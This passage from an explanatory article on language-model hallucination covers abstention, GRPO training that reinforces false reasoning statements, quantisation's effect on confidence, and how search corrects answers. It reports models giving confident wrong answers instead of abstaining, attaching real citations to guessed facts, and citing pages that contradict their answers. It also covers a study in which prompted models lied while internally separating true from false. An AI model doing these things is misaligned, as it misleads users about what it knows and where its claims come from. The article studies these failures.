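In this part of the study, amplifying the later components by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. A small classifier that read the components separately chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the margin's sign, and cut needless abstentions to 13%. The models' calculations therefore contained more useful information than their first word showed.

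The 27% figure shows that a model can contain a usable signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. It is not a hallucination rate for factual questions, because the researchers did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, and two of their three sets test whether a supplied text is sufficient. The results also do not directly explain why a model invents the founding year of a museum, since that question has an answer, which the model may not store.

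### How training can reinforce invented facts

Post-training may also teach a model new falsehoods. Many developers now train models to write out their reasoning, then reward them if the final answer is correct. This works well in mathematics, where a model can recover from a wrong approach. On a factual question, the reasoning may contain false statements that don't affect the final answer. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retract that, and still correctly name Everest as the highest mountain. The reward then reinforces the whole response, including the false statement.

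Atmakuru and Goyal measured this effect in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026). They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two sets of factual questions, one about general knowledge and one about stories the models had first studied. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a factual error.

The researchers collected false facts from reasoning that led to correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false fact as one of the options. They compared how often the models chose it before and after the training step that rewarded it. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with only 0.17 points for false facts that the models produced on questions they did not train on. The increase for false facts that the models had withdrawn was within 0.18 points of the increase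 for the rest.

The effect was generally strongest on hard questions, probably because of how the training method, GRPO, shares out credit. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question:

credit = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If only one attempt is correct, its credit is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6. If seven are correct, each gets (1 − 0.875)/0.33, or about 0.38. A false statement in the only successful attempt at a hard question is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in a successful attempt at an easy question.

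Training also made the models less likely to abstain. When "None of the above" replaced one of the wrong answers, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training with the reward than before. Kalai and colleagues describe the same bias in tests, but here it acts directly on the weights.

An increase of about 5 points is modest, and choosing a false option from a list differs from stating it unprompted in conversation. Atmakuru and Goyal make this second point, though they also found that the probability of writing the false statements rose after training. Their evidence shows one way a model can learn falsehoods, but not how many of the errors in released models arise this way. The effect was not clearly larger in smaller models. Among the four Qwen models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the smallest had the lowest increase on general knowledge and the second highest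 on the stories.

### What quantisation does to confidence

Quantisation could increase guessing if it made a model more confident in wrong answers or reduced the difference in confidence between right and wrong ones. These are separate effects. If a model's confidence falls by ten points on every question, its calibration changes, but confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

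Early evidence suggested that quantisation made calibration worse. Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, tested 4-bit GPTQ on models that are now several generations old. On HellaSwag, the average probability that LLaMA-7B gave to the right answer fell from 56.8% to 53.7%, and three other models of similar size lost 0.6 to 1.4 points. Calibration error generally rose, and confidence changed most on questions where the original model was already unsure. But the models were badly overconfident even before quantisation, and their average confidence in wrong answers was about 95% both before and after.

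Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that quantising models to 4 or 8 bits mostly caused small changes. Calibration improved for some combinations of model and task and worsened for others. Confidence dropped a lot in a few cases, including by 13% for a 4-bit Llama 2 7B when detecting toxic language and by 10% for a 4-bit Mistral 7B on HellaSwag.

The two studies disagree even about Mistral 7B on HellaSwag, where Proskurina and colleagues found that average confidence stayed at about 97%. The studies used different quantisation methods and measured confidence differently, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Most of their tasks involve common sense, reading or classification, so they provide little evidence about confidence in names and dates.

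A more relevant comparison comes from Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, who gave 3,000 trivia questions to Llama 3 8B at 16 bits and in a Q5_K_M build, which uses mostly 5-bit weights. Cacioli measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, then calculated how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. On this AUROC scale, 0.5 is again chance:

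| Subject | Q5_K_M | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and literature | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science and technology | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The subjects rank in the same order at both precisions, and the average is 0.66 for the quantised build and 0.67 for the original. Confidence was a weak guide to correctness in both versions.

A second measure in the same study, the M-ratio, gave very different results. It adjusts for how well the model performs on each subject, and a value of 1 means that confidence is as informative as that performance would predict. Arts and literature had the lowest M-ratio in the quantised build, at 0.61, and the highest in the original, at 1.54. The subjects' rankings in the two versions were uncorrelated. However, the ratio becomes unstable when the performance measure it divides by is small, as it was for some subjects,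 so the reordering is weak evidence that quantisation changed anything important.

Cacioli tested one model and made the comparison only after a training experiment had failed. The comparison also used 5 bits, a precision at which Migdał found no loss of knowledge in a larger model. At 4 bits and below, Wu and colleagues found that models could be quite confident in answers that compression had made wrong.

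### Whether quantised models still separate true from false

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) introduces *TruthfulnessEval*, a set of tests that measures whether quantised models can recognise true statements. In one part, the model labels statements such as "The city of Jilin is in China" as true or false. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 97.2% of simple statements correctly at 16 bits, and 95.1% and 96.8% in two 4-bit versions. One 2-bit version labelled 68.5% correctly, and did no better than chance when statements contained "not". An exception at 4 bits was an AWQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, which fell from 91.8% to 73.7% on statements that joined two claims with "and".

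The researchers then examined the values passing through each layer of Llama 3.1 8B as it read a statement. They trained simple classifiers on these values to tell true statements from false ones on five topics, then tested them on a sixth. In the upper layers, accuracy was close to 100% for both the original model and a 4-bit AWQ version. Accuracy stayed that high when the prompt told the model to lie, although such prompts often made the written answers false at every precision.

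A 4-bit model can therefore keep an internal distinction between true and false that its output does not reflect. This resembles what Nguyen and colleagues found for unanswerable questions. But in this test the researchers supplied the statements, so the model only had to recognise the truth, which is easier than recalling it. Many of the statements also concerned well-known facts. The result does not show that a model that invents a museum's founding year represents that year internally as wrong.

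None of these four studies directly measured how often quantisation turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer. Fu and colleagues came closest, using the open questions in TruthfulQA and having another model grade whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. Llama 3.1 8B gave informative answers to 27% of questions at 16 bits and to about 23% in the 4-bit versions, with almost no change in truthfulness. At 4 bits, the model seems to have given slightly more evasive answers rather than guessing more often. One 2-bit version gave informative answers to 44%, so heavier compression may have a different effect. This is very little evidence, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions rather than obscure facts.

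### Knowledge and guessing vary separately

How much a model knows does not determine how often it guesses when it lacks an answer. The SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues and OpenAI make this clear when converted into hallucination rates, meaning wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions. (Both sources use the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions.) The figures for the first four models come from rounded scores, so they are approximate:

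| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered three times as many questions correctly as o4-mini, but both almost always guessed when they did not have the answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini had about the same accuracy as o4-mini and a third of its hallucination rate.

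More recent models also differ widely in hallucination rate. AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, uses the same definition of that rate. The June 2026 figures below are the firm's results as quoted in a personal blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
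| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |

Differences in training are a more likely explanation than size for why some very large models guess more. The blog post argues that size is the cause, but its evidence is thin, since it compares only five models and estimates the size of the closed ones. It also describes Fable 5 as one of the biggest models in the world, yet that model's rate was about half DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

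The two open models in the table, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and GLM-5.2 (753 billion), are far too large for a laptop. For models that do fit, the closest comparison is by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that the share of unanswerable questions that models preferred to answer varied almost fourfold. A model that rarely answers such questions may still hallucinate often about obscure facts.

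For someone running a small model, the tendency to guess can matter more than a modest loss of knowledge. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of hard questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 60%, meaning it gives false answers to 60% of the remaining questions. It then answers 42% of all the questions falsely. If quantisation lowers its accuracy to 27% and the hallucination rate stays the same, false answers rise to about 44%. If the quantised model guessed half as often when it lacked the answer, false answers would fall to about 22% with no gain in knowledge.

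## How search corrects an answer and leaves the model unchanged

A small model that does not store a museum's founding year can still give it correctly if the year is in the prompt. In the earlier example, such a model gave the right year, 1887, a probability of only 1.2%. If a program adds a page containing the founding year to the prompt, that probability might rise above 90%, because the model can copy the year instead of recalling it. A search tool adds such text to the prompt without changing the model's weights.

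### From the question to a cited answer

A language model only produces text, so a separate program has to run the search. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, describe the usual loop. The model writes reasoning, which may include a search query between two agreed markers. The program extracts the query, runs it and adds the results to the end of the text. The model then continues from the longer text with another query or an answer. A limit on the number of rounds stops the loop from running forever.

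For the museum question, the weights and the supplied text contribute different things at each step:

| Step | From the weights | From the supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | A judgement of whether the model knows the year | The question and a description of the tool |
| Write the query | A choice of search terms | The museum's name |
| Receive results | Nothing | Titles, addresses and short extracts |
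| Open a page | A choice of the result about the right museum | The text of the page |
| Copy or combine | The ability to tell the founding from a later move to a new building | The year 1887 |
| Answer and cite | The wording of the sentence | The year and the page's address |

The first step depends heavily on the weights, even when the prompt explains what to do. The tool description in *FutureMind* (2026), a method for improving small models, instructs the model to search when its own knowledge is insufficient, when the question concerns recent events, or when it meets an unfamiliar term. To apply the first condition, the model needs some ability to estimate whether it can answer correctly without searching.

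Models differ greatly in how well they choose when to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) offered a search tool to several models. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used it for 90% to 92% of questions beyond their knowledge and 1% of questions they could already answer. A Mistral model never searched when it could already answer, but it used the tool for only 20% of questions beyond its knowledge.

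*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's technical report on an open model, points out that stored knowledge also helps a model write the search query. For instance, a model that knows the museum's former name can search for both names.

The page may give the year only indirectly, for example by stating that the museum celebrated its 125th anniversary in 2012. The model then has to subtract 125 from 2012 to get 1887. Both numbers come from the page, but the ability to subtract comes from the weights. Other questions need several pages. To say whether the museum is older than the town library, the model has to find two dates and compare them.

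The citation at the end shows which page the program supplied, but it doesn't prove that the year came from that page, because a model can attach a real address to a year it has guessed.

### Fixed retrieval and optional search

Some systems search on every question instead of letting the model decide when to search. In this approach, called fixed retrieval, the program looks for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model writes anything. This is the standard form of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model can't skip a search, but the program also adds text to questions the model could have answered alone. An optional search tool avoids that extra text, but the model may guess when it should have searched.

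Fixed retrieval shows the effect of added text because nothing else changes. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 2,255 questions from Natural Questions, a set drawn from Google searches. The model answered 15.1% correctly with no passages and 42.7% with five. The passages contained the right answer for 65% of the questions, so even if the model had read them perfectly, it would have had to answer the rest from its weights.

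The component that finds the passages is often a language model too, and users can quantise it separately. In the researchers' tests, quantising the part that encodes the question to 4 bits changed between 548 and 731 of the 2,255 answers, depending on the method. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, because many changes did not affect whether the answer was right and others cancelled out.

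Better passages raise the ceiling. In *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 300 questions from each of three tests, first closed-book and then with passages that people had labelled as relevant:

| Test | Closed-book | With the right passages |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 19% | 68% |
| Natural Questions | 31% | 74% |
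| SciFact (checking scientific claims) | 59% | 81% |

The gain was smallest on SciFact, where the model only has to choose a label for each claim and can often guess correctly.

### Why reading survives compression better than recall

Compression damages a model's ability to recall facts sooner than its ability to read them from the prompt. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, showed this by pruning models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They measured how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original level:

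| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with supporting text | 50% |
| Natural Questions, with supporting text | 60% |
| DisentQA, with text that gives a made-up answer | 70% |

The last task, DisentQA, is the strictest test of reading. Its text contradicts the real fact, and only the text's made-up answer counts as correct, so recall cannot help. In the other tasks with supporting text, a model could ignore the text and still answer from memory.

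The same difference appeared between models of different sizes. Jin and colleagues compared OPT models, which all trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion to 13 billion parameters reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5% of its original level. With supporting text, they could go down to 6.7 billion parameters before losing that much.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while a small set of parameters may be enough to read any of them. Their idea resembles Li's contrast between facts and skills, but it is still a conjecture. An experiment on LLaMA-13B gives it some support. Pruning the feed-forward layers harmed recall more than pruning the attention layers did, while a task that relied on examples in the prompt depended on both kinds of layer about equally.

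Pruning is not quantisation, but Sathyanarayanan and Xu found a similar pattern when they rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. They compared closed-book trivia with CoQA, where the answer is in a short passage, and LongBench, which includes documents of up to 8,000 tokens. The table shows how much of its original score each model lost, using the better of the two 4-bit settings for Qwen3-4B:

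| Model | TriviaQA, closed-book | CoQA, short passage | LongBench, long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24% | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26% | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 3% | not tested |

The scoring may exaggerate the contrast a little, since CoQA gives partial credit and the trivia test does not. But LongBench also gives partial credit, and the losses there were much larger than on CoQA. Qwen3-4B lost about as much on reading long documents as on recall.

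A model's ability to read supplied text therefore survives quantisation less well when the text is long. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that 4-bit quantisation reduced accuracy at finding information in long texts by up to 16%, with larger losses in languages other than English. A program makes better use of a 4-bit model's remaining abilities if it adds a few short extracts to the prompt rather than whole pages.

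With a well-made 4-bit model, search mostly supplies facts that the model was too small to store or recall, since rounding lowered recall by only a few points in tests by Wang and colleagues.

### Small quantised models with documents

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2024) ran an early test of small quantised models with retrieval in *The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They compared 16-bit and 4-bit AWQ versions of six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had to predict a user's rating of a product from that user's earlier reviews, or write a title for a scientific paper in the style of its author.

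Quantisation barely changed OpenChat's accuracy. With five retrieved documents, its average error on the ratings was 0.238 at 16 bits and 0.234 at 4 bits, while the memory it needed fell from 28 GB to 4.2 GB. Quantisation hurt LLaMA2 much more, raising its error on the ratings by 80% when documents filled its 4,096-token prompt. With the same amount of text, Llama 3 8B's error rose by 23%.

Yazan and colleagues concluded that a small model that does a task well at 16 bits will also do it well at 4 bits. The models they tested are now old, and the tasks, which involved imitating a user's taste or style, are quite different from looking up a date. The study is still useful as early evidence that 4-bit models could work with retrieved text, and that long prompts made some of them fail.

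A newer study is far more pessimistic about factual questions. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested 4-bit models with up to 7 billion parameters and gave them a passage containing the answer. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B had failed closed-book, it answered only 14.6% correctly with the passage. It also got 41.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Pandey combines the two effects as follows:

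net change = share unknown × gain − share known × loss

For the 7-billion-parameter model, which knew 18.5% of the answers, this gives

0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = +4.2 percentage points.

With passages from an ordinary search, the gain was 8.0 and the loss 51.2, and the net change was about −3 points. But that search covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the top five results contained the answer for just 16.3% of questions, so the passages usually could not have helped.

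Pandey's other result is harder to dismiss, because every passage contained the answer's text. Strict scoring explains part of it. The reply that the Eiffel Tower "was constructed between 1887 and 1889" was marked wrong because the expected answer was "1889". Accepting such replies would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Some passages may also have lacked the needed information, because a program chose them by searching for the answer's text. A passage could mention Denmark without saying that Jutland is there. But removing the lowest-scoring 15% of passages barely changed the results, which suggests that bad passages were not the whole problem.

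Quantisation is unlikely to be the main cause, since Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits also did worse with ordinary retrieval than without it. Small models do not always read this badly. The 4-bit models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested still scored between about 0.75 and 0.82 out of 1 on CoQA, and Qwen3-8B nearly tripled its accuracy when given five passages.

Liu and colleagues also got much better results from a very small model. They took 926 questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly with search and gave the evidence it had found to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 74.7% correctly. They compare this with 47.9% when a 1.7-billion-parameter model did its own searching. The 47.9% matches that model's score on a separate set of 500 questions, so part of the difference may come from the choice of questions. Even so, a model of this size could use good evidence most of the time, and finding it was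 probably the harder part.

### A smaller model with search against a larger one without it

If recall needs many parameters and reading needs few, a small model with search should be able to beat a larger one without it. Yandex, the Russian technology company, reported that its smaller model with search "substantially outperformed" its larger model without search on the same set of short factual questions.

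Yandex does not name the two models, so the comparison cannot show how many parameters a search tool can make up for. The smaller one may also be too large for a laptop, since the model the report introduces has 80 billion parameters and its predecessor had 235 billion.

Giving Qwen3-8B five passages raised its accuracy by 27.6 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points on Li's test of factual recall. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give a rough sense of scale and make Yandex's result unsurprising.

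To find out why search helped, Yandex's researchers also checked whether the training text included web pages that were useful for answering the test questions. Only 35% of the pages were in the final training text. Filters had removed another 24% from the raw collection, and the remaining 41% had never been in it. Some of the missing facts may have appeared on other pages, but a larger model trained on the same text could not have learned the rest. Search gives a model access to these missing facts, as well as to facts it was trained on but did not store.

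The advantage is clearest for short questions. Yandex notes that complex requests may need several searches, which take longer and can fill the prompt with irrelevant text. The company therefore wants its models to store broad knowledge and use search for rare or recent facts.

### The same question with the tool off

After the model uses search to answer the museum question correctly, its weights file is unchanged. The year 1887 was only in the prompt. If the user starts a new conversation with search turned off and asks again, the model calculates the same probabilities as before the search, 1.2% for 1887 and 2.1% for 1905. A program that always takes the most probable token will produce 1905 again, with the same confident wording.

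A user can easily miss that the model hasn't changed. Within one conversation, the page usually stays in the prompt, so the model may keep giving the right year even after the user turns search off. Some applications also save notes from past conversations and add them to new prompts. In either case, the model is reading the year from the prompt, and it will go back to guessing once the program leaves that text out.

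The correction does not carry over to similar questions either. A page about one museum helps the model answer questions about that museum, but not about the founding of any other. Changing what the model can produce without supplied text would require changing its weights, for instance through further training.

### How many errors remain

When a model searches on some questions and skips the search on others, its overall error rate is a mixture of two rates:

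wrong overall = s × wrong with search + (1 − s) × wrong closed-book,

where s is the share of questions on which the model searches. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 65% of questions closed-book and to 10% with search, and it searches on 90% of questions. Then

wrong overall = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 65% = 9% + 6.5% = 15.5%.

The skipped questions make up a tenth of the total but produce about 42% of the wrong answers. With the same two error rates, the total rises quickly as the model searches less:

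| Share of questions searched | Wrong overall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 0% | 65% |

The formula assumes that the skipped questions are as hard as the rest. If the model mostly skips questions it can answer, and gets only 20% of them wrong, the total in the first example falls to 11%. If it skips questions on which it is confident but mistaken, and gets 90% of them wrong, the total rises to 18%. For an accurate estimate, the closed-book rate should be measured on the skipped questions.

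GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast come close to the favourable case, since they rarely searched for what they already knew and usually searched for what they did not. Small models seem less able to skip searches safely. Liu and colleagues had models answer some of their own search queries from memory, starting with the ones they were most confident about. When the models did this for 10% of queries, Qwen3-32B lost only 0.6 points on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from more than one article, while two versions of Qwen3-1.7B lost about 15 points. Both small models had been trained to search every time, so the test may have been unusually hard for them.

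A model that skips a search can still avoid a false answer by abstaining. The Mistral model in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* skipped the search on 152 questions beyond its knowledge. It abstained on 59% of them, answered 28% correctly and got 13% wrong. A model that guessed more often would have given many more false answers at the same search rate.

Small models can do worse on both parts of the formula. Their closed-book error rate tends to be higher because they know less, and they may also search less. Without special training, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 1.72 searches per question, compared with 3.02 for Qwen3-32B. Liu and colleagues read the small models' output and found that some had guessed an answer and others had failed to format the search request correctly.

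## Why answers can stay wrong after a search

A search tool corrects a wrong answer only if the model uses it, finds a page with the right fact, reads the relevant part, and uses that fact instead of the answer it would have given without searching. If one of these steps fails, the model can still give the wrong answer, sometimes with a citation. Facts that changed after a model's training are useful for studying this, because an outdated answer shows that the model did not use newer evidence.

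### When the model does not search

The footballer Anthony Gordon moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona in 2026. A model trained before the move may have learned the old club from many pages, so it can answer with high confidence and without searching. Telling it to search only when unsure doesn't help, because its confidence was justified when training ended. To search anyway, the model would have to treat a footballer's club as a fact that can change.

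*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites a study by Kale in which four models failed to use their built-in search on 6.1% to 12.5% of the questions that needed it. The Mistral model in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* did much worse, skipping the search on 80% of questions beyond its knowledge.

Skipping a search can greatly reduce accuracy when the fact has changed. Walters and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna open questions about such facts. Of the questions it answered, it got 23% right from memory and 92% right with search.

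Models may also get facts wrong when they only half know them. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items than on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a few mentions of a real item in the training text make a model more likely to guess. Those mentions might also lead a model to skip a search, though the researchers did not test this.

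### Queries that look in the wrong place

In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's own website, with Chriss's name in the query. It got 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on the site. Luna had searched for pages that connected Chriss with the job, but a search for PayPal's current CEO might have turned up Lores.

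Missing background knowledge can cause the same problem. If a user uses a medicine's brand name to ask about a new warning, a model that does not know the generic name may miss documents that use only the generic one.

There is little evidence on how often bad queries cause wrong answers. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI. Six popular models with search tools answered questions about the news, and they were weakest at finding the relevant reports. Liu and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-1.7B, which did much better with evidence gathered by a larger model than a model of the same size did with evidence from its own searches. However, finding evidence also involves choosing among search results and deciding when to stop, so neither study shows how often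 the queries alone were at fault.

### Results the model does not open

Walters and colleagues removed the query from the problem by using frozen retrieval, which gives every model the same saved search results. They first collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers had reported:

| Subject | Facts |
|---|---|
| Drug labels | 62 |
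| Company finances and stock listings | 52 |
| Athletes' clubs | 47 |
| Deaths of well-known people | 43 |
| Senior company officers | 13 |
| Cancer classifications of chemicals | 8 |

For 223 of these facts, the researchers saved a list of ten search results, each with a title, an address and a short extract, or snippet. Every query about a fact returned the same list, however the model worded it. In 62 lists, the page with the right answer was missing, so the researchers added it. The models could open pages and search within them.

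In the main test, each model judged two versions of a claim, one with the current value and one with the outdated value. The table below also shows how often the models answered without opening a page and how often a page they cited contradicted their answer, which Walters and colleagues call an unfaithful citation. Those two columns also cover other types of prompt, such as open questions.

| Model | Parameters | Claims right, closed-book | Claims right, with search | Search lift (points) | Opened no page | Unfaithful citations |
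|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion (5.1 billion active) | 51.0% | 93.1% | 42.1 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion (3.6 billion active) | 52.1% | 92.4% | 40.3 | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion (18 billion active) | 53.6% | 93.8% | 40.2 | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | undisclosed | 54.6% | 89.6% | 35.0 | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 45.7% | 77.2% | 31.5 | 64.6% | 4.9% |
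| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 31 billion | 47.6% | 77.5% | 30.0 | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 58.4% | 85.4% | 27.0 | 76.0% | 9.4% |

Search helped every model a great deal. Without search, scores were close to 50%, roughly what guessing would give when half the claims are true. With search, most models judged about nine claims in ten correctly, but even the best got about 6% wrong, even though the right page was always available.

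Qwen3-8B's score rose the least with search, partly because it started from the highest closed-book score. With search, it judged more claims correctly than Gemma 4 31B, a model almost four times its size. The scores also leave out abstentions. Qwen3-8B gave a verdict on 221 claims closed-book and 355 with search, so the two percentages cover different sets of claims. Its number of correct verdicts rose from 129 to 303.

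Comparing Qwen3-8B with gpt-oss-20b shows that size alone does not determine how well a model uses search. gpt-oss-20b has more total parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, fewer than half as many as Qwen3-8B. It opened at least one page in 92% of episodes (runs of the search process on one prompt), while Qwen3-8B did so in 24%. On simple open questions with search, gpt-oss-20b was the most accurate of all the models at 95.4%, while Qwen3-8B reached 85.8%. Gemma 4 31B is larger than either but usually opened no pages. Training in tool use may explain more of these differences than size does, but the study did not test this.

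Opening pages did not make gpt-oss-20b reliable at every task. In another task, the models had to find one outdated line in a short list of otherwise true facts about a person or drug. gpt-oss-20b missed it in 22% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 17%, Qwen3-8B in 33% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 2%.

Numerical precision could also be a cause of the gap between these models. The company serving Qwen3-8B ran it at 8 bits, while those serving the gpt-oss and Gemma models ran them at 16. Rounding to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy very little, so it is unlikely to explain why Qwen3-8B opened so few pages, but the study's results do not rule it out. The study also included no model identified as a 4-bit build, the kind most people download.

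### What snippets leave out

Across all seven configurations, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. The difference was much larger in sports. Among the open models, 20.2% of sports answers based only on snippets were outdated, compared with 2.1% of those that cited an opened page, although the second figure comes from just 48 answers.

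In the saved search results, at least one snippet named the current club for 72% of the athletes, and at least one named the old club for 70%. A model that read only the snippets would often have seen both clubs, and might have chosen the one that matched its memory. For drug labels, the snippets contained the new information in only 8% of cases, so the model nearly always had to open a page to find it.

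These comparisons do not prove that skipping the page caused the errors, because Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B produced most of the snippet-only answers and may have made more mistakes for other reasons. Snippets can also be enough to judge a claim correctly. When Luna used OpenAI's own search instead of the saved results, it opened no page in 54% of episodes but still judged 97.5% of claims correctly. OpenAI's tool returned 23 results per search on average, which may have made the snippets more informative.

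Some questions seem to be hard for many models. In the tests with saved results, 13% of answers were outdated on prompts where Luna had given an outdated answer using OpenAI's search, compared with 5% on prompts that Luna had answered without this error.

### When memory or the prompt overrules the page

To find out whether access to the right page was enough, Walters and colleagues took 50 claims that named an athlete's former club. The right verdict was always "inaccurate". They compared how often three models accepted the false claim with no evidence, with the saved search results, and with the athlete's current Wikipedia page already in the prompt:

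| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the page in the prompt almost eliminated the errors in the first two models. Gemma 4 31B opened no page in any of its 14 failures with search, though doing so would have given it the information it needed.

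For Qwen3-8B, however, search increased the number of false claims it accepted from 1 to 16, probably in part because snippets naming the old club seemed to confirm them. The transfers happened after its training, so it may have accepted only one false claim without evidence because it rejected most claims or declined to judge them. It still accepted eight false claims when given the correct page, so unopened pages cannot explain all its errors.

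The researchers looked for the cause inside the models. A model normally produces token scores only after its last layer. A method called the logit lens converts the values from an earlier layer into token scores, which gives an idea of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

They applied this to prompts about athletes who had changed clubs. Each prompt began with a short list of facts, including the athlete's old club, and ended just before the model had to name the current one. A second version added the athlete's current Wikipedia page. They then tracked the scores of the old and new clubs from layer to layer.

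In Qwen3-8B, the new club usually moved ahead of the old one in the upper layers. It kept its lead in the 40 cases where the model answered correctly. In the 13 cases where the model repeated the old club, the new club also tended to lead at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. Just before the last layer in those 13 cases, the old club typically ranked second among all possible tokens and the new club eleventh. So the page had affected the model's calculations even when its answer did not change.

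The page changed the scores less in the failed cases. The figures below are averages for Qwen3-8B over the upper third of its layers:

| Outcome | Change in new club's score | Change in old club's score | Total shift towards new club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +9.46 | −7.39 | 16.85 |
| Old club repeated | +3.42 | −2.41 | 5.83 |

If the old club led by 10 points before the page was added to the prompt, a shift of 16.85 points towards the new club would put it ahead, but a shift of 5.83 would not. For Anthony Gordon, the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 at one late layer and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and Qwen3-8B answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

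gpt-oss-20b showed the same late reversal and repeated the old club in 34 of 57 cases. Gemma 4 31B did so in only 9 of 71, and in those cases the old club rose first and stayed ahead. A late reversal is therefore not the only way for a model to end up with the outdated answer.

The list of facts in the prompt also named the old club, so the experiment does not isolate a conflict between memory and evidence. The model may have followed that statement rather than the page, regardless of what its weights contained. The lens is also approximate, and near the end of the network its reading matched the model's actual answer about 85% of the time. The researchers did not alter the scores inside the model to see whether the answer changed, so they described the failure without establishing its cause.

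The position of the question may matter too, because retrieved pages come after it and a long page can separate it from the answer. When Walters and colleagues repeated the full prompt after every opened page, the models corrected 41 of 157 failed checks for an outdated line. Qwen3-8B corrected 16 of 61, but Gemma 4 31B corrected only 1 of 22. The researchers reran only the failures, so chance could account for some of the corrections.

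### Real sources beside unsupported claims

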